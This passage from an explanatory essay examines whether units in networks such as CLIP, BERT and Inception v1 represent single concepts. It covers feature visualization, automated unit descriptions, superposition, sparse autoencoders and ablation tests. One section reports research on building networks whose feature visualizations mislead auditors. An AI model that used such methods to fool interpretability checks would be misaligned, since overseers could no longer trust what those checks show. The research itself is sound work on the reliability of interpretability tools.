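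Only mistaken identifications can show whether a unit responds to a person or to whoever is identified as that person, because the two match in every other case. Gale and colleagues used only photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, so their data can't show whether unit 1199 responds to monarch butterflies or to whatever AlexNet classifies as a monarch.

The comparison with the patient is incomplete, because a person can learn something new about an unchanged photograph. CLIP's image encoder receives only pixels, so its identification can change only if the picture does. A system that combines an image encoder with a language model allows a closer test. A researcher could keep the photograph and change the accompanying text from "Halle Berry arrives" to "Halle Berry's impersonator arrives". A unit in the language model that fired with the first text but not the second would resemble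 a signal that followed the patient's belief. A unit for Berry's facial features would respond the same way with both texts.

### The person, the theme or closeness to the person

The Trump unit in CLIP fires strongly for Donald Trump and more weakly for people close to him, which fits at least three interpretations. The unit might represent Trump himself and respond to his allies as a side effect. It might represent his politics, with Trump as the clearest example. Or it might measure how closely a picture is associated with him.

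The experiment with eleven people at microphones can't distinguish between these labels, because every picture of Trump showed him as a public speaker, which presents the person and his politics together. Evidence from Pence and Bannon can't either, because both are close to Trump and part of his politics.

Pictures that separate Trump from his politics would be more useful. A photograph of him as a property developer in the 1980s shows him without his later politics, while a photograph of a rally crowd can show the politics without him. A relative who stays out of politics is connected to him but not to the politics. If the unit fires for the 1980s photograph and hardly at all for the rally or the relative, it represents the person.

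Goh and colleagues report that the unit also responds to the words "The Wall", which counts against the view that it responds only to the person. The Hitler unit in CLIP is a more striking case because it responds to his face and Nazi symbols but also to German food, which is neither the person nor his politics. That unit seems best described as responding to things associated with Hitler, although a weak response to food could be a side effect.

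A label that allows for degrees can fit better than a yes-or-no label. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a unit's activations are 30 for Trump, 15 for Pence, 12 for Bannon, 3 for Obama and 0 for Steve Jobs. The label "Trump" predicts 1 for Trump and 0 for everyone else, and its correlation with the activations is 0.85. The label "closeness to Trump", with predictions of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, has a correlation of 0.99. But the second label has an unfair advantage if the researcher chose its numbers after seeing the activations, so people who haven't seen the activations should rate the closeness.

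### Reading a name

A response to the written name rules out a label based on the face alone, but it doesn't show that the cell or unit represents everything the name stands for. A learned link between some letters and a face would be enough to produce the response. Quian Quiroga and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the invariant responses probably come from experiencing different pictures and words in association with the same person.

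Kreiman sets a higher standard for calling a response semantic, meaning that it reflects what things mean rather than how they look. A tennis ball looks more like a lemon than a tennis racket, but it is used with the racket. A system that represents meaning should group the ball with the racket, so this is another test where competing labels lead to different predictions.

To show how little a selective response proves, Kreiman trained a small network to sort images into six categories: biological cells, Labradors, fire ants, sports cars, roses and ice. It was right 78 percent of the time on images it had not seen, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. Its training included no information about what a rose is, beyond which images belonged together. Kreiman therefore proposes networks like this as the null hypothesis, so that researchers would claim that a cell encodes meaning only if such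 a network can't explain the cell's responses.

Feucht and Bau cite Kreiman's chapter as evidence that he now doubts the line of work that began with the Halle Berry cell. His argument about the small network concerns how to interpret selective responses, and it applies better to photographs than to names. We would not expect a network trained only to sort photographs of faces to respond to the letters "Halle Berry", so such a network does not explain the cell's response to her name.

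For CLIP the null hypothesis has to be stronger, because the model learned from captions and can recognize written words. Some of its associations seem to come from spelling. Goh and colleagues found an "angel" unit that also responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. The city's name means "the angels", but a map of California has no visual connection to angels.

Written words can also override what a picture shows. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a photograph of a chihuahua, and it ranked "Chihuahua" highest, with a probability of 17.5 percent. When they wrote "pizza" on the photograph eight times, the probability of "pizza" rose to 83.7 percent and that of "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5 percent. People are also slower and make more mistakes when a word conflicts with what they see, as when "green" is printed in red, but they can usually still recognize a dog in a photograph with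 writing on it.

A CLIP unit might respond to the concept of Halle Berry, or it might only link the letters of her name to her face. To tell these apart, a researcher could show it a picture of the words "the actress who won an Oscar for *Monster's Ball*". The description leaves out her name, so a link to those letters would not make the unit fire. The reverse test is a road sign for the German city of Halle, which contains her first name but has nothing to do with her. People may have used the Oscar description in captions, though, so facts that rarely appear next to her picture would be better.

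### Examples from a dataset

Researchers usually label a unit by looking for what the dataset examples that activate it most have in common. These are real inputs, so they are easy to interpret, and nobody has to guess the concept in advance. But the label can only reflect the kinds of inputs the dataset contains.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that the sentences that activate a unit most can suggest different concepts in different datasets. The language model BERT summarizes each sentence as 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a unit. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that activated unit 221 most were about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, the top ones showed people taking things out of pockets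 and briefcases. Someone who used only the Quora questions could have called this a unit for song titles.

The researchers had two annotators look at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was random or came from the top of a ranking. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 units but in only 4 of 29 random sets, so the patterns were real. However, the units averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text.

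The annotators did just as well with random directions, which are sums of all 768 numbers with random weights, finding a pattern for 27 of 33. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore no evidence that the unit itself is special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the 768-dimensional space, and sentences about similar things lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours that share a subject. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in a country may share a dialect, but "north" doesn't mean that dialect, and the northernmost towns in another country will share a different one.

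Some patterns carried over between collections. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a unit's activation for 27 percent of unit-word pairs in the novels and 22.7 percent in the Wikipedia passages. It changed steadily in the same direction in both collections for 5.9 percent of pairs, compared with about 3 percent expected if the patterns were unrelated. So a label from one collection is a little more likely than chance to hold in another, but usually it won't.

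The researchers recommend testing a label on several datasets. For a Halle Berry unit, film stills, news photographs and family pictures would be a reasonable start. Film stills alone would show mostly actors, so they would rarely test whether the unit responds to anything else.

### Edited images and feature visualization

Researchers can also make synthetic images that vary one property at a time, as in work on curve detectors, where they drew curves of many angles. For people, they can edit photographs, for example by putting another actress's face on a photograph of Berry as Catwoman and leaving the costume, pose and lighting unchanged. If the unit stops responding, the face mattered. An edited image may contain traces of editing that photographs don't have, so a control should include an edit that replaces Berry's face with her face from another picture.

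Feature visualization doesn't need a hypothesis about which concept the unit responds to. It starts with an image of random noise, calculates how each pixel should change to raise the unit's activation, changes every pixel slightly, and repeats this many times. Feucht and Bau trace the method to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan, who tried it on networks that recognize handwritten digits. Units in early layers seemed to respond most to lines and curves, and units in late layers to whole digits.

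Feature visualization can suggest things that a researcher wouldn't have looked for. When Goh and colleagues visualized CLIP's unit for South Africa, the image contained the word "Imbewu". They looked it up and found it was a South African television drama.

They also developed a version that steers the image towards a theme, such as faces or text, using a collection of images of that theme. This is useful for units that respond to a subject in several forms. But steering towards faces makes a face likely to appear whether or not the unit normally responds to faces, so only the identity of the face is evidence about the unit.

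Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether feature visualization is reliable. They first built networks that produce misleading visualizations. They added a few units to an image classifier, including a detector that distinguishes photographs from optimized images. The final unit copies a unit for feathers when the input is a photograph and a unit for donuts when it is an optimized image. Its visualization therefore shows a donut, although it responds only to feathers in photographs. Doing this for the whole last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In a different network, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without any loss of accuracy.

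Such tricks require access to the network, so they matter mostly if a company wants to mislead an auditor. The more relevant test used an unmodified network, Inception v1. The researchers visualized units in its last layer, where each unit's category is known, and compared the activations that the visualizations and real photographs produced in earlier layers. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations from a cat visualization were about as similar to those from cat photographs as the activations from photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Visualizations therefore activate a unit by a largely different route from photographs.

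Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on the method. If all you know about a neural network is which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and the values of both, you can't guarantee a better prediction of the unit's activation for a new image than the midpoint of those values. You can't even be sure of telling whether the new activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest.

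The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that visualizations usually mislead. But it is relevant to the problem of rival labels. A visualization of unit 244 with webs and a red mask would be consistent with a response to Spider-Man, to his costume or to anything with webs, and it wouldn't show how the unit responds to a photograph of a real spider. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualization for exploring, not for confirming, and always together with real examples.

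### Descriptions written by language models

Looking at examples by hand takes too long for a network with hundreds of thousands of units. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 units of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote each description from texts that activated the unit strongly, then used the description to predict the unit's activations on ten texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Only about 1,700 units, or 0.6 percent, had a description that scored at least 0.8.

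Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of these best descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treated each one as the claim that the unit's activation is above zero for every text that fits the description and for no other text.

To look for misses, they prompted another language model for 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. To look for false positives, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the unit and used the model to check whether each one fit the description. In a manual check, more than 95 percent of the test sentences were valid.

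On average, a unit fired for 64 percent of the texts that fit its description (recall), and 50 percent of the texts that made it fire fit the description (precision). Huang and colleagues swap the two names, as Oikarinen and colleagues do. The F1 score averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with units at random. The descriptions are therefore informative but far from accurate. For example, a unit whose description was about the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists fired for Einstein but not for Stephen Hawking.

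The threshold of zero may be too strict, since it counts a barely active unit as firing. Ignoring weak activations might have raised precision, though it would probably also have lowered recall. More worryingly, GPT-4's own score did not identify the better descriptions, and its correlation with F1 among the 300 was −0.1.

The reason is how the ten texts are chosen. Five are the texts that activated the unit most, and five are random. Suppose a unit fires only for "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if a text with "2001" is among the ten. The top five won't include one, because the unit doesn't fire for it. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent.

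For a unit that responds to Halle Berry, a mistaken description such as "women who played Catwoman" would be even harder to catch. If one picture in 100,000 shows another actress who played Catwoman, the chance that five random pictures include one is about 1 in 20,000. The test has to include such pictures on purpose, as Huang and colleagues did by generating examples from each description.

Other studies have the same problem. Oikarinen and colleagues, who fitted 19 existing evaluation methods into one framework, list two later studies by Anthropic that also scored descriptions on a mixture of top and random inputs, the kind of sample that did badly in their label tests. Showing people only the strongest inputs and asking whether the description fits may be the most common method, and it failed the tests too.

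A good score for an explanation of a unit doesn't show that the unit is important. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that automated scores measure the quality of an explanation and can't distinguish genuine features from spurious patterns. A unit could fire reliably for Halle Berry because of an accident of training, and "Halle Berry" would still accurately describe when it fires.

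Vague wording also makes descriptions hard to test, because people who disagree about what a description predicts can't agree on whether it failed. More than 30 percent of the descriptions from the OpenAI study contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't make clear whether the unit should fire for a question mark. Similarly, "Halle Berry and related people" would fit both a unit that fires for Michelle Pfeiffer as Catwoman and one that doesn't.

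## Units with several meanings and concepts spread over many units

Some units respond to several unrelated things, so no single concept describes them accurately. For example, unit 4e:55 of the image classifier Inception v1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues call such units polysemantic in *Zoom In* (2020).

### How to rule out a shared feature

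Cat faces and car fronts both have a pair of round, shiny spots, so a unit that detected such pairs would fire for both while having only one meaning.

Olah and colleagues checked this with feature visualization. If the unit needed only two shiny spots, the optimized images should have shown little else, but they showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Goh and colleagues, who discuss the same unit, add that the cat's head was complete and that the car had chrome and corners. Whiskers and chrome each raised the unit's activation, although cars have no whiskers and cats have no chrome. They concluded that the unit detects "cat or car".

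Geirhos and colleagues found that optimized images can activate a unit by a different route than photographs do, but this unit also responds to photographs of cats and cars. A further test would be to cover the headlights in photographs of cars. If the unit detects paired shiny spots, it would then stop firing.

A unit can respond to several kinds of picture without being polysemantic. Another unit in Inception v1 responds to dog heads facing left or right, and Olah and colleagues traced how it combines earlier units for the two directions. It has one meaning because both kinds of picture show dog heads. CLIP's unit 244 is harder to classify, since a spider and a man in a costume are different things that share a theme.

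Polysemantic units also make a network harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and a researcher can't tell from the weight alone which matter.

### Conjoined units and the missing San Francisco unit

To estimate how common units with several meanings are in CLIP, Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer. They judged 38 (76 percent) interpretable, nine (18 percent) polysemantic with interpretable parts, and three (6 percent) uninterpretable so far. Their 95 percent confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64 to 88 percent.

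The interval accounts for chance in which 50 units were drawn, but not for mistakes in judging them. The researchers judged the units themselves, and "interpretable" is a looser standard than "responds to one concept". The Trump unit would presumably count as interpretable, although it also responds to hats and slogans. The researchers say that, in their experience, single units were easier to interpret than random directions. A count would have been more useful, because annotators in the BERT study found patterns in random directions as often as in units. They could have mixed 50 random directions with the 50 units and classified all 100 without knowing which was which.

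Some of CLIP's polysemantic units have meanings that seem related. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another responds to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these units "conjoined" because their meanings overlap superficially, here in spelling, and then generalize in different directions. The Philadelphia unit isn't just a spelling detector, since it responds to more than the letters "Phil".

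They suggest that such a unit could be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart. The words may also still be hard to distinguish in some pictures, such as those with very large type. Or sharing a unit between similar-looking words may save space. They haven't ruled out coincidence, which is a real possibility in a layer this large because any two concepts have many ways to overlap.

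Other concepts seem to have no unit of their own. When researchers at OpenAI ran their own photographs through CLIP, it could often recognize San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. Despite their best efforts, they found no San Francisco unit. When they estimated how much each unit contributed to the answer, it did not break down into units with obvious meanings such as "California" and "city". They believe the activations encode the information as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units, or in some more complicated form.

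The evidence that CLIP recognizes the city so well is partly anecdotal, and a failed search can't prove that a unit doesn't exist. But the researchers could examine every unit's activations and had a precise idea of what to look for, so their failure to find a unit is much better evidence of absence than failing to find a cell with an electrode.

### The counting argument

A shortage of units would explain why San Francisco has no unit of its own. The layer has about 2,560 units, but CLIP has to distinguish far more things, since captions on the internet name cities, brands, animals, films and thousands of famous people. If CLIP distinguished as many things as an adult can recognize, 10,000 to 30,000, at most 9 to 26 percent of them could have their own unit. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) presents this as a case of the pigeonhole principle, since units have to respond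 to several features when there are more features than units.

The network can share units because few of these things are present at once. A photograph might show ten of the 10,000. If each thing had its own pair of units, this layer could identify about 3.3 million things, and confusion would arise only when several of them appeared together. The full condition in the 2026 paper is that the number of features present at once is much smaller than the number of units, which is much smaller than the total number of features.

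A defender of concept neurons can accept this argument, which shows that not every concept can have its own unit. Concluding that no concept has one requires the further premise that the network treats all concepts alike, and the defender should reject that premise. A layer could give 1,000 important concepts a unit each and spread the other concepts over the remaining 1,560 units.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, provide some support for the defender. They trained tiny networks to store more features than they had room for, and varied how much each feature mattered for the network's score. With two features and room for one, the network ignored the second feature, stored both on the same unit, or dropped the first and gave the second the unit to itself, depending on the second feature's importance and rarity. The switch between these outcomes was abrupt.

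The idea that important features get their own units fits the finding that Trump has a unit in every CLIP model that Goh and colleagues examined, while Halle Berry seems to have none. But rarity makes a dedicated unit less likely. In an experiment with 20 features and room for five, the least important features began to share space first, and as the researchers made all the features rarer, even the most important ones ended up sharing. Any one person is rare in a collection of 400 million pictures, so a person would have to be important enough to offset that rarity.

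Elhage and colleagues also propose defining a "feature" as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit. San Francisco could then be a feature even though CLIP has no unit for it, because CLIP may be too small. They admit that the definition is slightly circular. It also makes such claims hard to refute, since a defender can always say that the network was too small.

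### Five features on two units

Storing more features than there are units, as overlapping directions, is called superposition. In the simplest version that Elhage and colleagues studied, a list of features x passes through a smaller layer h, and the network tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W shows how one feature affects the units of the small layer. To recover a feature, the network multiplies each unit's activation by its entry in that feature's column and adds up the results to get a score. The bias b and ReLU then set low scores to zero.

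With five features and two units, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were absent. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 percent it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

Suppose that the five features are unrelated things, and that the arrow for Halle Berry points along the first unit. The activations for each thing on its own are then the cosine and sine of its angle:

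| Thing present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Halle Berry | 1 | 0 |
| Lighthouses | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Pizza | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Tubas | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Snow | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The network uses unit 1 to recover all five things, but a researcher who looked only at that unit would take it for a Halle Berry unit that also responds weakly to two related things, lighthouses and snow. Neither has anything to do with her, and the unit responds to them only because their arrows are next to hers. It would even pass the strict localist test on pictures of one thing at a time, because its lowest activation for Berry is 1 and its highest for anything else is 0.31.

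When Berry appears alone, the scores are 1 for her, 0.31 for lighthouses and snow, and −0.81 for pizza and tubas. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying ReLU leaves 0.69 for Berry and zero for everything else. Slightly longer arrows and a more negative bias would raise the 0.69 to 1.

The scheme fails for five of the ten possible pairs of concepts. A picture of Berry with a pizza gives the activations 0.19 and 0.59. The scores are then 0.19 for Berry, 0.19 for pizza and 0.62 for lighthouses, so after the bias the network outputs only a lighthouse. This is a small example of Bowers's superposition catastrophe. The network recovers neighbouring pairs, such as Berry and lighthouses, correctly.

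Whether the scheme is worthwhile therefore depends on how often things appear together. If each thing is absent from 90 percent of inputs, two or more appear together in about 8 percent. If each is absent from 80 percent, two or more appear together in about 26 percent, which helps explain why the network stored only four things in that case.

In a layer of 2,560 units, two randomly chosen arrows typically have a cosine of about 0.02, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon, so each feature barely disturbs any other. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of their toy results carries over to real networks, but Olah and colleagues had already seen features sharing units in Inception v1. One layer has a unit that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such unit and spreads the car feature over several units that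 mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, deliberately produced polysemantic units in a network trained on children's stories. They first trained a small language model in which only eight of the 8,192 units in each layer could be active at a time. They looked closely at 20 units and could name a specific subject for each, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. They then trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary units to imitate one of the sparse layers.

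Each of the sparse units mapped mainly to about 20 of the ordinary units, and each ordinary unit drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One ordinary unit responded to a mix of body parts after the word "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". Squeezing a sparse layer into a smaller one is therefore enough to produce polysemantic units, but this doesn't show that ordinary training does the same, because the researchers supplied the sparse layer.

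Sparse units that were often active together overlapped more in the smaller layer than units that rarely were. Superposition could therefore still explain why the Trump unit's weaker responses go to Trump's associates instead of to arbitrary things like lighthouses, though this pattern seems to count against it. If features that occur together tend to share units, Pence could be a separate feature that overlaps with Trump's, and the activations would look the same.

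### Several meanings without superposition

A network can have polysemantic units even when it has enough units to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer has two units and only two features to represent, Halle Berry and lighthouses. Unit 1 could output the sum of the two features and unit 2 the difference, Berry minus lighthouses. Unit 1 then responds to two unrelated things, but the features don't interfere with each other, because adding the two activations and halving the result gives the Berry feature exactly.

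In some layers, nothing favors lining features up with single units. If a layer has no activation function, you can rotate its activation vectors and adjust the next weights to match, and the network's output stays the same. An activation function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, which encourages features to line up with units. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis, and they think it only makes sense to ask what a unit means in layers that have one. The 768 numbers that BERT produces for a sentence probably don't have one, which may be why Bolukbasi and colleagues found random directions just as easy to interpret as single units.

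A calculation can also need units that mix quantities. For example, a network can multiply two numbers with simple units by using xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. A unit that responds to x + y seems to have two meanings, although the network has only two quantities to represent and mixes them to compute the product.

In other cases the unit has one meaning, but the researcher doesn't recognize it. Someone who had never heard of the film *Airplane!* would probably call a unit polysemantic if it responded to both airplanes and Leslie Nielsen, who acted in the film.

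If the features are only rotated relative to the units, there are at most as many feature directions as units, and a suitable rotation recovers them all. Under superposition there are more features than units, so no rotation can recover them all, and a researcher needs a longer list of directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to produce that list. It takes a layer's activations x, computes a score for each of many more candidate features, keeps the K highest scores, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds the activations from what remains:

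z = TopK(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts the weights to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Because only K entries of z can be active at a time, each entry should come to stand for something specific.

In the pentagon example, the autoencoder can undo superposition if it has five entries, uses the five arrows as weights, and sets K to 1. Pizza alone produces the activations −0.81 and 0.59. The pizza entry scores 1 and no other entry scores above 0.31, so the autoencoder keeps only the pizza entry and multiplies its arrow by 1, which restores the original activations. The pizza entry therefore detects pizza, although neither unit is specific to pizza.

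That detector is a direction. A single unit is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others, so every test of a concept neuron applies to directions too. A direction gives one number for each picture, so a researcher can compute its precision and recall at a realistic base rate, compare rival labels for it, and remove it to see what changes. A Halle Berry direction that also responds to other women dressed as Catwoman is not specific to her, and the same is true of a unit.

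Directions need more protection against chance matches than units do, because they depend on the list length and value of K that a researcher chose, whereas units are already part of the network. A longer list also provides more candidates that could match a concept by chance.

### Evidence for and against sparse autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues could check whether sparse autoencoders find the right directions because they knew how their own network worked. Each output of one layer is the sum of eight vectors from a set of 8,192. They trained an autoencoder with 8,192 entries and K set to 8, which is the ideal case for the method, and compared each true vector with the closest one the autoencoder had learned.

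The average cosine was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. Random directions would score about 0.24, so the autoencoder had learned something, but it mostly failed to find the units that were there. A transcoder, which has a similar design but predicts a layer's output from its input instead of from the output itself, reached 0.709 and also did better in every other setting tested. The autoencoder may do better in larger networks.

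The same three researchers and three others had already criticized sparse autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some weights stayed at random values. When they used five features to predict a concept, the partly random versions did only 3 to 8 percent worse. A version whose output directions could move only slightly from their random starting points reconstructed the activations about as well as a fully trained one.

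These results mainly discredit the scores. If a partly random autoencoder scores nearly as high as a fully trained one, a high score can't show that the features exist in the network. Some of the features may still be real, but finding out requires testing each one, as with units.

Other researchers have gone back to studying units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's units give as sparse a description of what the model does as sparse autoencoder features do. About 100 units were enough to control how a model matched verbs to their subjects. For questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of units for the intermediate step, and changing those units' activations changed the answer.

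This weakens the case for adding a second network, but it is not evidence for concept neurons. A small set of units for "the state this city is in" is a sparse code, but each unit in the set may also have other functions, so a short description does not imply that any unit in it has a single meaning.

### Networks built to have clearer units

Another approach is to change the training so that units become easier to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues did this by limiting how many units are active in a language model trained on stories. They had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 units from the examples that activated them most strongly, then use each description to tell ten texts that activated the unit from ten that didn't. GPT-4o-mini was right 87 percent of the time for this model, compared with 61 percent for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

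This test has the weakness that Huang and colleagues identified, because ten texts on which a unit is silent will rarely include a near miss. The 87 percent therefore probably overstates how accurate the descriptions are, though the gap between the models is large. The sparse model also needed eight times as many units per layer to predict text as well as the ordinary one, as expected from the counting argument. Its subjects are those of children's stories, and Korznikov and colleagues say that a model this small can't represent world knowledge, so it isn't a suitable model for finding a unit for an actress.

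Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the connections between units instead. They trained language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. A unit with few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated calculations. The parts of the network that performed a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability.

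In one task, the model had to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It used one unit that was positive for both kinds of mark and another that was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the researchers checked the parts they had identified on all of the training data, some kept the same meaning and others didn't.

In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network, or that their models were too narrow. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

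Models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. Finding clean units in a sparse model also doesn't show that CLIP has such units, because the researchers changed the training to produce them.

### Choosing between a unit and a direction

For CLIP, the claim that a concept has a direction is much weaker than the claim that it has a unit. CLIP's match score uses a set of weights for each caption, and those weights are a direction. CLIP therefore has a direction for "a photo of Halle Berry" and for any other caption someone types in, including captions for things it can't recognize.

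The direction is interesting only if it does well on a large and varied set of pictures. It should score high for Berry in a school photograph, a drawing and a costume, and low for other actresses dressed as Catwoman. If it passes, CLIP represents her as a distinct person, which is most of what people find striking about the Halle Berry cell, but the representation may involve hundreds of units. If a single unit passed the same tests, it would also show that the network had concentrated the concept in that unit, so that no caption or second network was needed to find the right combination of units.

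## Causal role: does the network use the unit as a sign of the concept?

To show that a network uses a unit as a sign of Halle Berry, a researcher has to establish three facts, each with its own experiment.

| Fact | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The concept can be read off the unit | Record the unit for many pictures and predict from its activation whether Berry is in them |
| The concept drives the unit | Change the picture so that only Berry's presence differs, and record the unit |
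| The unit drives what the network does about the concept | Keep the picture, change the unit, and record the network's answer |

Each fact can hold without the next. A unit that responds to red carpets would help an observer predict when Berry is in the picture, but it would also fire if another woman stood on the same carpet. A unit that does follow Berry may feed into weights close to zero, so the answer barely depends on it. The third fact isn't enough alone, since a unit for the Academy Awards could raise the scores of captions about Berry and about every other winner.

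Most of the evidence in the earlier sections concerns the first fact, and controls such as the other Catwomen help test the second. Only an experiment that changes the unit itself can establish the third.

### Switching a unit off and forcing it on

To test whether a unit is necessary for recognizing Berry, the researcher runs a picture of her through the network, then runs it again with the unit fixed at zero, which is called an ablation. If the unit is necessary, the network's score for Berry should fall. To test whether the unit is sufficient, the researcher takes pictures without Berry, sets the unit to the value it normally has for her, and checks whether the network now identifies her in them.

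*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) combined forcing units on and forcing them off in networks that generate images. Its average causal effect starts with the share of the image that shows a concept when the units are forced on, minus the share when they are forced off. The paper divides this difference by the concept's usual share, so that rare and common concepts can be compared. If trees normally cover 10 percent of an image, and cover 30 percent with the units on and 5 percent with them off, the effect is 2.5.

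Either test needs controls, and the simplest is to repeat it with randomly chosen units. In one image generator, Bau and colleagues removed 20 units that people had flagged as sources of visual flaws. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units were removed.

Random units can be a weak control because many of them are at or near zero for any given picture, so setting them to zero changes little or nothing. A fairer control for a Berry unit is a unit that is about as active for the same pictures and has outgoing weights of similar size.

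The third control is to test unrelated concepts. In the previous section's example, two units stored five things as overlapping arrows, and unit 1 had an activation of 1 for Berry. If you set unit 1 to zero for a picture of her, the network outputs nothing. If you set it to 1 for a blank picture, the network outputs Berry. The unit passes both tests, but it also affects other concepts. Setting it to zero for a picture of pizza leaves the two units at 0 and 0.59, and the network outputs 0.25 for lighthouses and 0.04 for pizza. An experimenter who tested only for Berry would miss that the unit also helps to represent pizza.

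The effect of ablating a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared setting units to zero with setting them to their average, and found zero significantly less damaging. A unit's average is nearly zero if it fires only for one person who rarely appears in the data, but it can be far from zero if the unit is rarely inactive.

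### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether the most selective units are also the most important. They studied three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They used CCMAS to measure each unit's selectivity for the class that activated it most, then set the unit to zero and recorded how much the network's error on new pictures rose.

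In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that explaining a network through its highly selective units may be misleading, though they tested selectivity only for whole classes, not for features such as wheels.

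Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can barely change overall accuracy but greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from a version of AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Those two classes account for about half of the overall loss, since 38 points averaged over 365 classes is 0.1 of a point. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

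For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. But with 365 classes and only 200 test pictures for each, any disturbance will hurt some class by chance, so the largest drop is bound to look large. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared units with random directions. They rotated the layer's activations at random, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated everything back. These ablations did less damage to their worst-hit class than ablations of real units, so the concentrated damage is a property of units, not of directions in general.

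The class that a unit's removal would hurt most is partly predictable. Given how well each unit matched various visual concepts, a simple classifier named the right class 39 percent of the time on copies of the network trained from other random starting points, compared with 0.3 percent for random guessing. Still, selectivity is only loosely related to damage. According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the change in the worst-hit class's accuracy is about −0.22, so removing more selective units does somewhat more damage. Some selective units are critical for one class, but many selective units are unimportant.

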